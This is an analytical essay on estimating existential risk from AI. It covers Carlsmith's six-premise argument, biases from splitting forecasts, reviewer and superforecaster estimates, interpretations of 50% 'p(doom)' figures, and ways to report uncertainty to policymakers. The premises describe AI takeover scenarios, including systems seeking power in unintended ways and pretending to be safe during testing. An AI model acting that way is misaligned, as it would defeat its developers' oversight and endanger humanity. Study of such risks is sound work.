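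| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
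| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit all six premises. The estimate also depends on the date. If the first premise were certain, the product would be 7.9%.

He was least sure about the third premise. Systems might pretend to be safe, but he thought developers would be looking for this fairly specific behaviour, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the defeat of humanity.

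In a note dated May 2022, Carlsmith put his total above 10%. He left the six probabilities unchanged, so readers can't tell which premises he had reconsidered. Raising the third to 60% and the fifth to 52%, for example, would bring the total to 10%.

### Even odds, once and six times

Someone who knows nothing about AI and gives even odds on whether it will cause a catastrophe puts the probability at 50%. If the same person, with no more information, instead gives even odds to each of the six premises, multiplying the six probabilities gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

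The result depends on the number of premises, which the writer chooses. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives the basic argument in four steps: some systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of those have the wrong goals, they seek power, and humanity's loss of power is a catastrophe. Even odds on each step would give 6.3%. Carlsmith's appendix has a three-premise version, for which even odds would give 12.5%.

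If the evidence supports Carlsmith's probabilities, the linear model with a weight (w) of 0.2 on the default turns them into 62%, 74%, 42%, 62%, 42% and 86%. Their product is 4.3%. Someone with the same evidence who answered only the single question would say 14.1%.

| Version | Supported total | Total with w at 0.2 | Total from even odds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 5.1% | 14.1% | 50% |
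| Three premises | 4.6% | 6.1% | 12.5% |
| Six premises | 5.1% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

In the three-premise version, Carlsmith gives probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to slightly less than his original total. The pull toward equal odds raises the three-premise total but lowers the six-premise total, although both versions describe the same risk. In the log-odds version of the model, asking about the risk as a single question would give 8.8%, while splitting it into six premises would give 4.7%.

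### When splitting helps

Splitting the question removes most of the error in this example, but largely because of the particular numbers. The pull lowers the four premises above 50% and raises the two at 40%, so some of the errors cancel. For other people they don't:

| Evidence supports | Supported total | Six premises, w at 0.2 | One question, w at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every premise | 0.0001% | 0.0034% | 10% |
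| 50% for every premise | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11.3% |
| Carlsmith's probabilities | 5.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| 95% for every premise | 73.5% | 40.5% | 68.8% |

The sceptic's total in the first row is 34 times too high, but it is still only about 1 in 29,000, whereas the single question would have produced 10%. The single question is more accurate for the pessimist in the last row, lowering the total by 5 percentage points instead of 33.

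When the forecast is split into six premises, the equal-odds default pulls the total toward 1.6% instead of 50%. This is a good correction only if the total the evidence supports is closer to 1.6% than to 50% by the relevant measure, and forecasters disagree about that. An analyst therefore can't recommend splitting as a neutral way to remove the default.

If the 50% default had the same weight, w, for every premise, it can't have had much effect on Carlsmith's own total. He gave the last premise 95%, so w can be at most 0.1. Removing a pull of that size would raise his total only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

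### The objection to long chains

Critics say that splitting a forecast into many stages makes the total probability too low. The objection comes from *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which Carlsmith attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of the nomination, which is what even odds on each of the last two stages would give. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

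Yudkowsky mainly objects that people multiply the wrong probabilities. A candidate who has survived four stages has probably shown some unexpected strength, so the later stages should look easier than they did at the start. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. In an extreme case, one unknown fact about AI might make Carlsmith's six premises either all true or all false. If there were a 50% chance that the fact made them all true, the probability of all six would also be 50%. Someone who gave each premise 50% without considering the others would arrive at 1.6%.

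Carlsmith discusses this problem and two others. One is that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the final probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can't reach more than 26% with six premises, or 11% with ten. The other is that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, for example if developers build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He accepts the second point and calls his estimate a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

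His reply to the others is that a short argument can mislead too. A single question can make it easy to overlook how many things would have to go wrong, and some events really do require many steps. A possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He wrote the shorter version partly to test whether the number of premises mattered, but doubted that it helped much because he was already used to thinking in terms of six. He had also deliberately made his answers consistent across versions, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

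*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) concludes, with 75% confidence, that the method gives systematically low answers, but warns against treating "fallacy" as a settled verdict. That warning seems right, because the multiplication rule is exact and the dispute is about how well people estimate the probabilities they multiply.

People underestimate a premise that deserves 95% if they are reluctant to give high probabilities or if they default toward equal odds. Only the default toward equal odds also makes them overestimate a premise that deserves 10%. Multiplying the probabilities of many unlikely premises could therefore give a total that is too high, which the usual objection leaves out.

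### Steps to catastrophe or steps to safety

Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the list of premises may bias estimates downward because it is framed around how humanity might avoid catastrophe rather than how to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He compares this to an objection by another reviewer, Nate Soares, that the risk may be more naturally described with "or" than "and", because there are several separate ways for things to go wrong.

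The result of defaulting to even odds depends on whether the premises lead to catastrophe or to safety. If six things must all go right for humanity to be safe, even odds on each give a 1.6% chance of safety and a 98.4% chance of catastrophe, the reverse of the result for Carlsmith's list.

A smaller pull can matter almost as much. If the evidence supports a 95% chance of safety, spread equally over the six requirements, each should get about 99.1%. With w at 0.2, the person gives each one 89.3%. Those probabilities multiply to 51%, leaving a 49% chance of catastrophe. The same person would put the risk at about 4% with Carlsmith's list and 14% with a single question.

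Carlsmith's appendix also has positive versions of his argument, but they don't make this change. One gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be possible and affordable. If they are, it gives a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build, and if they are much harder, an 80% chance that humanity avoids disaster anyway. Any one of the three is enough to avoid the catastrophe. Unlike a list of safety requirements, these are the same questions as before with the answers subtracted from 100%, so the default pulls the total exactly as it did before.

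### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published a table of the reviewers' probabilities, to which he later added. The ten named reviewers, who include philosophers and researchers on AI risk, disagreed enormously:

| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
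| Soares | 95%, assuming only premise 1 | Merged with 4 and 6 | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Two anonymous reviewers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist, gave totals of 2% and less than 0.001%. The equal-odds default tends to bring people's answers closer together, so it can't explain the gap between Thorstad and Soares. Thorstad's 0.1% also means that his w for that premise is at most 0.002 in the linear model.

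Most of the totals match the product of the reviewer's six answers, so they don't show what the reviewer would have said if asked directly. Kokotajlo's total is an exception. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65%, partly because of the multiple-stage problem. A pull toward 50% would explain little of this gap. His highest answer was 98%, so w, the weight on 50%, can be at most 0.04 if it is the same for all six answers. Correcting for a weight of 0.04 would raise the product only to 48%.

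In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised his answers came to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought the long chain of premises might have lowered his total. A default toward equal odds could also explain the gap, since a w of only about 0.03 would raise a direct guess from 0.4% to 2%. At least one of his figures needed revising, but the gap alone doesn't show which.

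### Twenty-one superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the six premises to 21 superforecasters. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions online with others. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports their final medians from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
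| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the answers above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Total given by the forecasters | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the early premises were more likely than Carlsmith did, and the later ones much less likely. He changed his view only somewhat in response. One reason was that the last premise is partly an ethical question about the value of a future without human control, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that.

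The superforecasters' total of 1% is about five times the product of the medians. Medians from different people needn't multiply to the median total, so this gap doesn't by itself show that the long chain pushed the total down. In the first round, when the superforecasters worked alone, the product of the medians (0.9%) was higher than the median total (0.3%).

Individual answers are more useful. One superforecaster gave a total probability of 5%, but their six answers multiply to 0.007%. Another gave 15%, but their answers multiply to 0.4%. The first forecaster's last three answers were 7%, 5% and 6%. These look more like the probability that all the premises up to that point are true than the probability of each premise given the earlier ones. If so, the forecaster made the error Yudkowsky warned about, but confirming this would require asking them.

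The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it existed by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance of both. The later deadline may explain why this is higher than 1%, but the two questions also define the AI systems differently.

### Uncertainty about each premise

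Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. The total ranged from about 1% when he gave every premise a low probability to about 40% when he gave every premise a high one.

An entry in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk examined this kind of uncertainty. The author surveyed 42 people in the AI risk community, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey used steps adapted from Carlsmith's, but dropped the 2070 deadline and separated AI that escapes human control from AI that people misuse. The author then gave each step a range of possible probabilities and calculated the resulting range of overall risk. The headline estimate was 1.6%, which matches 1/64 only by coincidence, and more than half of the resulting cases had a risk below 3%.

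An invented example with two steps shows how this works. Suppose the right probability for each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and that learning one would tell you nothing about the other. The average for each step is 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. The possible totals are:

| Probabilities of the two steps | Chance of this case | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 25% | 1% |
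| 10% and 90%, in either order | 50% | 9% |
| 90% and 90% | 25% | 81% |

In three cases out of four the total is 9% or less, because one low step is enough to make it low. But the average of the totals is 25%, and that is the probability someone should give if they don't know which case is true. The essay's result describes a typical case and doesn't show that the ordinary product is too high.

The example also assumes that the two steps are unrelated. If their probabilities were always either both 10% or both 90%, the average total would be 41%. Carlsmith saw the same problem in his own attempts to sample from ranges, which missed some of the connections between premises.

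The essay's survey asked people for an overall probability as well as a probability for each step. The overall estimates were generally close to the products of the step probabilities. This is some evidence against the idea that splitting the forecast into steps causes a large bias, but most of the respondents already knew the debate about AI risk, and the author found that some had understood the questions differently.

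### Checking the whole against the parts

It is useful to collect both kinds of estimate from the same expert because they can go wrong in different ways. Good Judgment did part of this by asking the superforecasters, after they had estimated the premises, whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. But having already calculated the product could have influenced their answers, as could the question's opening explanation that long chains may bias totals downward.

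A better procedure would get the direct estimate first:

1. Ask for the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.
2. On another day, ask for the probability that no such catastrophe happens by then.
3. Ask for each step to catastrophe, and repeat before each one which earlier steps the expert should assume have happened.
4. Ask what would have to go right for humanity to be safe, and get a probability for each requirement in the same way.
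5. Work out the total from each list, show the expert all the results, and ask for one set of numbers that fits together, with reasons for any change.

The second question is a complement check, which can't detect the default but can still make an expert reconsider. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an early post of Carlsmith's argument, one reader pointed out that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that the disaster won't happen, which struck the reader as "an awful lot of confidence". An expert who is comfortable with 5% but not with 95% is being inconsistent.

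For the person in the running example, whose evidence supports 5% and whose w is 0.2, the results would be:

| Question | Implied risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2070 | 14% |
| No catastrophe by 2070 | 14% |
| Six steps to catastrophe | 4% |
| Six requirements for safety | 49% |

Averaging these answers would give about 20%, which is worse than three of the four. The expert should instead look for the source of each difference. Suppose the direct estimate is 10 points higher than the total from the steps. If the expert can name a route to catastrophe that the list leaves out and that is likely enough to account for those 10 points, the list is incomplete. Otherwise, either the direct estimate is too high or the probability given to one of the steps is too low.

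The safety list needs the closest look, because an answer of 89% for each requirement gives each about a one in nine chance of failing. An expert who only meant "very likely" may decide that 99% is closer. It helps to offer a scale on which 99.5% is as easy to choose as 90%.

An analyst can also calculate w from the direct estimate and the six steps if the pull is linear and equally strong for all seven answers. The analyst tries different values of w, removing the pull from every answer, until the six corrected steps multiply to the corrected direct estimate. In the example this happens at 0.2, which recovers the supported total of 5.1%. If the expert rounded the direct answer of 14.1% to 15%, or even to 10%, the corrected total would still be about 5%. This method is much less sensitive to rounding than the earlier corrections because Carlsmith's premises are mostly far from 0% and 100%.

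The calculation would attribute the gap to the default even if something else caused it. For the superforecaster who gave a total of 5% and a product of 0.007%, it would produce a w of about 0.1, although that person more likely misread the later questions. The expert therefore has to explain the gap before any correction is made.

None of these reviews shows that reconciled forecasts are more accurate. Researchers could test this with AI questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether a company will release a certain kind of system and whether regulators will then restrict it. They could randomly assign forecasters to estimate the overall probability, the probability of each step, or both and then reconcile them, and compare the groups' accuracy.

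## Claims that AI catastrophe is a coin toss

Few public estimates of AI risk are explained in as much detail as Carlsmith's, which rests on six premises. Most are single numbers from an interview or a book, and some of the best known are at or near 50%. To interpret one, a reader needs to know which event it refers to, what period it covers, and why its author chose that number.

### Three estimates in their original settings

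Emad Mostaque co-founded Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He put the chance of "doom" at 50% in an interview that Liron Shapira published as *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. He gave no deadline, though he expected AI to take off within the next few years. His reason was that "the outcomes are just very binary". He argued that developers train AI systems without teaching them values, which could end very badly once groups of these systems run essential services. He also thought AI could solve most of the world's problems if developers get it right. He saw few outcomes in between because he expected things to keep degrading once they start to.

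The equal-odds default needs a list of two outcomes, but Mostaque's explanation doesn't show that he relied on that default. He also described ways AI could go wrong, and he thought the risk would be lower when Shapira asked him to assume that everyone supported his plan for publicly owned AI, though he found it hard to see it falling below 30% or 40%. Someone who says 50% only to mean "I don't know" would have little reason to give a second figure.

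The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is often quoted as saying that AI catastrophe is a coin toss. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in 2024 that the risk is "more than 50 percent". The quotation omits the rest of his answer, which he gave at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Hinton added that he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that he considered 10% to 20% plausible after taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew. Deferring to others therefore moved his figure away from 50%, whereas a pull toward equal odds would have moved it closer.

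Sources use the lower range for different events. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, it is the chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. TechSpot quotes Hinton giving the same range for AI taking over and calling the estimate "just a wild guess". AI could take over without killing everyone, so the two events needn't be equally likely.

According to Aird, Toby Ord's one-in-two estimate in his 2020 book *The Precipice* is the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe, from AI or any other cause, and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. Ord set no deadline for this. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 6, and the risk from unaligned AI at about 10%. A 1 in 6 risk leaves an 83% chance of getting through to 2120, so the 33-point gap between that and one in two must cover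 later catastrophes and futures in which humanity survives but falls well short of its potential. Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Other entries near 50% in Aird's database also need context. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put civilisation's odds of surviving the century at "no better than fifty-fifty", which is an upper limit on the chance of survival. In a single 2014 interview, the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave 50%, 40% and 33% as the chance of humanity not surviving AI, and said his number "fluctuates a lot".

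### The principle of indifference

None of these people claimed that ignorance alone justifies 50%, but the principle of indifference is an old argument for that claim. Under this principle, if you have no reason to think any of n mutually exclusive outcomes more likely than another, you should give each a probability of 1/n. The equal-odds default, by contrast, is a description of what people tend to do. If the principle is correct, someone who knows nothing about AI should answer 50% to a two-way question, and the default is an error only for people who have evidence.

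The main objection is that the principle gives different answers for different lists. In the table, a catastrophe is either human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

| Outcomes on the list | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | Not listed | 1/2 |
| Extinction; no extinction | 1/2 | At least 1/2 |
| Extinction; disempowerment; muddling through; flourishing | 1/4 | 1/2 |
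| Catastrophe; muddling through; flourishing | Not listed | 1/3 |
| Extinction; disempowerment; temporary collapse; muddling through; flourishing | 1/5 | 2/5 |

The first two rows give catastrophe and extinction the same probability, 1/2, so they can both be right only if disempowerment without extinction has zero probability. The person had no reason to rule that outcome out. The four-outcome list gives 1/2 for catastrophe only because two of its four items are catastrophes.

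Dividing up time causes the same problem. Someone who is ignorant about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 is presumably also ignorant about each decade. If they give even odds to each of the seven decades from 2030 to 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 1 − (1/2)⁷, or 99.2%.

### When the evidence singles out a list

The best defence of the principle is that it applies only when the evidence for each outcome is the same. With an ordinary die, you could swap the labels "two" and "five" and everything you know would stay the same. Any argument for giving "two" a higher probability would work equally well for "five", so their probabilities must be equal. The same holds for every pair of faces, so each face has a probability of 1/6. The principle doesn't apply to "six" and "not six", because you know that "not six" covers five faces, each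 just like the six.

This answers the objection for dice, lotteries and, roughly, the hottest day of the week, but it requires care even in those cases. In the drug problem, many of Fox and Levav's students treated A and B as interchangeable, although the laboratory had tested A but not B.

No one has found a list of AI outcomes that are symmetric, meaning that they could be swapped without changing the evidence. If extinction and flourishing swapped places in everything known about AI, companies would be trying to cause extinction, and humanity would have a long record of failing to survive its inventions. Muddling through is not symmetric with either outcome, since it covers a wide range of ordinary futures. A person can still study the arguments on both sides and find them equally strong, but this is a judgment about evidence, and they would have to defend it as they would a judgment of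 5% or 90%.

A defender could instead appeal to a symmetry between any event and its absence. Someone who has no idea which way the arguments point has no more reason to say "it will happen" than "it won't". This is probably the strongest case for 50%, because it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the futures. But it applies equally to extinction, disempowerment, muddling through and flourishing, so each would get 50%, for a total of 200%. To avoid this, the defender needs a reason to apply the argument to only one of the four, and someone with such a reason is no longer completely ignorant.

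### The dispute over using such estimates in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that if a probability can't be derived from ignorance, policymakers might do better without one. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, but they are concerned about governments restricting people's freedom because of the results, since a government owes the public an explanation that reasonable people could accept.

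A forecaster could try to give that explanation in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing in history resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, where scientists can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but AI risk depends on technology and politics. The third is to offer a personal judgment and point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people's judgments differ too much to be useful. In the persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

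They also argue that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never answers below 1%. The second has a worse squared error on average, but only by about 0.0000003 per question, because few questions are affected and the errors on those are small. If the forecasters answered different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart.

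That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by the same reasoning roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. A researcher would need even fewer by asking only about rare events. If someone correctly gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens, so a researcher could in principle detect exaggerated risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor's other point still stands, because someone who is accurate about rare events in other fields may not be accurate about AI.

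They recommend policies that work for a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it, and that policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a good objection to their conclusion, though it doesn't make the estimates more reliable.

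Narayanan and Kapoor examine why forecasts may be too high and set aside reasons they may be too low. They justify this by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. With planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, however, the public expects the maker to show that the product is safe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, said he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed and points out that almost nobody would accept such a risk from any of those three products.

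Another commenter pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show, even if it is perfectly accurate. Mostaque's two answers come closer. If his plan would lower the risk from 50% to between 30% and 40%, its benefit is 10 to 20 percentage points. He was assessing his own plan, so an official would want other people's estimates too.

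### A fair coin and an unknown one

Axios notes that people inside an AI company can use a figure of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders may hear it as a measured rate, like the failure rate of a machine part.

Suppose one coin is known to be fair. Another has an unknown bias, and every chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Before any flips, the probability of heads is 50% for both. After that, the probability for the unknown coin is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which is the Bayesian sampler's formula with α set to 1:

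| Flips so far | Next flip is heads, fair coin | Next flip is heads, unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One head | 50% | 67% |
| Three heads | 50% | 80% |
| Ten heads | 50% | 92% |

A defender of single numbers can point to the first row. If you have to bet once, immediately, the coins are equally good bets, and knowing which is which wouldn't help. The difference matters if you can learn more before deciding, because watching a few flips would help a lot with the unknown coin, though not with the fair one. Governments deciding about AI can usually learn more, by paying for research or waiting for test results. An official who hears only "50%" can't tell whether more research or waiting would be worthwhile.

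### A die with three hidden sides

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to report the difference. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. His main example is a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three could be anything.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for a star |
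|---|---|---|
| Belief | Sides known to have a star | 1/6 |
| Plausibility | Sides that could have a star | 4/6 |
| Probability | Stars among the sides you have seen | 1/3 |

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of sides you know nothing about. If you saw all six sides, the three measures would be equal. For AI, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that sum to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. The probability is C / (C + N), so for the die it is (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6), or 1/3.

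An expert who says 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. In the first case, the expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. In the second, the expert has almost no evidence either way, so the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 99.7%. An answer of 50% is just as ambiguous. It could mean [0.5, 0.5, 0], as for a coin known to be fair, or [0, 0, 1], as for a coin you know nothing about.

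Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities could have the same Belief. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics had much stronger evidence against a catastrophe. This is only a mathematical possibility, and based on the participants' reasons, Lohn expects their Beliefs also differed.

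The method doesn't remove even odds altogether. For the completely unknown coin, C / (C + N) is 0/0, which has no value. Lohn notes that ignorance here amounts to a prior of 0.5. In effect, the formula starts from odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by C to N. An analyst who wants one number from an ignorant expert still has to decide how to treat the ignorance. Dividing it equally between the two outcomes, for example, raises the probability of a star from 1/3 to 5/12 and the second expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%.

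Experts' unstated starting probabilities matter even more when an analyst combines their answers. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If the rest represents certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives 4.2%, lower than either expert's answer. The rule multiplies their odds, 15 to 85 and 20 to 80, so it has the same weakness as extremizing when experts start from a low probability. If both had started from 1 in 1,000, combining their evidence properly would give about 98%.

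Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results. He also accepts that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, because they have had less practice. His advice to policymakers doesn't depend on any rule. He suggests they keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

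### Deciding with a range

Suppose an official is considering three measures against AI risk. Each is worth its cost only if the risk is above a certain level. One adviser gives a risk of 50%, and another gives a range of 1% to 60%:

| Measure | Worth its cost if the risk is at least | Decision at 50% | Decision with 1% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules for dangerous incidents | 0.5% | Adopt | Adopt |
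| Licences for the largest AI systems | 5% | Adopt | Unclear |
| A worldwide ban | 70% | Reject | Reject |

A single number gives the official an answer for every measure, but only the range shows that the case for licences depends on something the adviser barely knows. If the range is right, more research on the level of risk would help with the decision about licences but wouldn't change the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies are like the first measure, since they would be worth adopting anywhere in the range.

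The official loses a way to settle the middle case. One possible rule is to act on the top of the range, but this can justify almost anything, even the worldwide ban, which has a Plausibility of 99.7%. A danger that nobody has studied also tends to have a higher Plausibility than a well-understood one such as an asteroid impact, because no one has gathered evidence against it. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy and regards this as a possible benefit, though an official with a limited budget might reasonably disagree.

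Ranges are also harder to check. A forecaster who says 0% to 100% can never be wrong, and a wide range can result from a lack of effort as easily as from an honest lack of knowledge. Ranges don't avoid the equal-odds default either, since they also change with how the possible outcomes are divided.

The official can get some of the information the range leaves out by asking a narrower question. For the licences, the official only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 5%. An expert who can't choose between 10% and 60% can still answer that and explain which evidence would change the answer.
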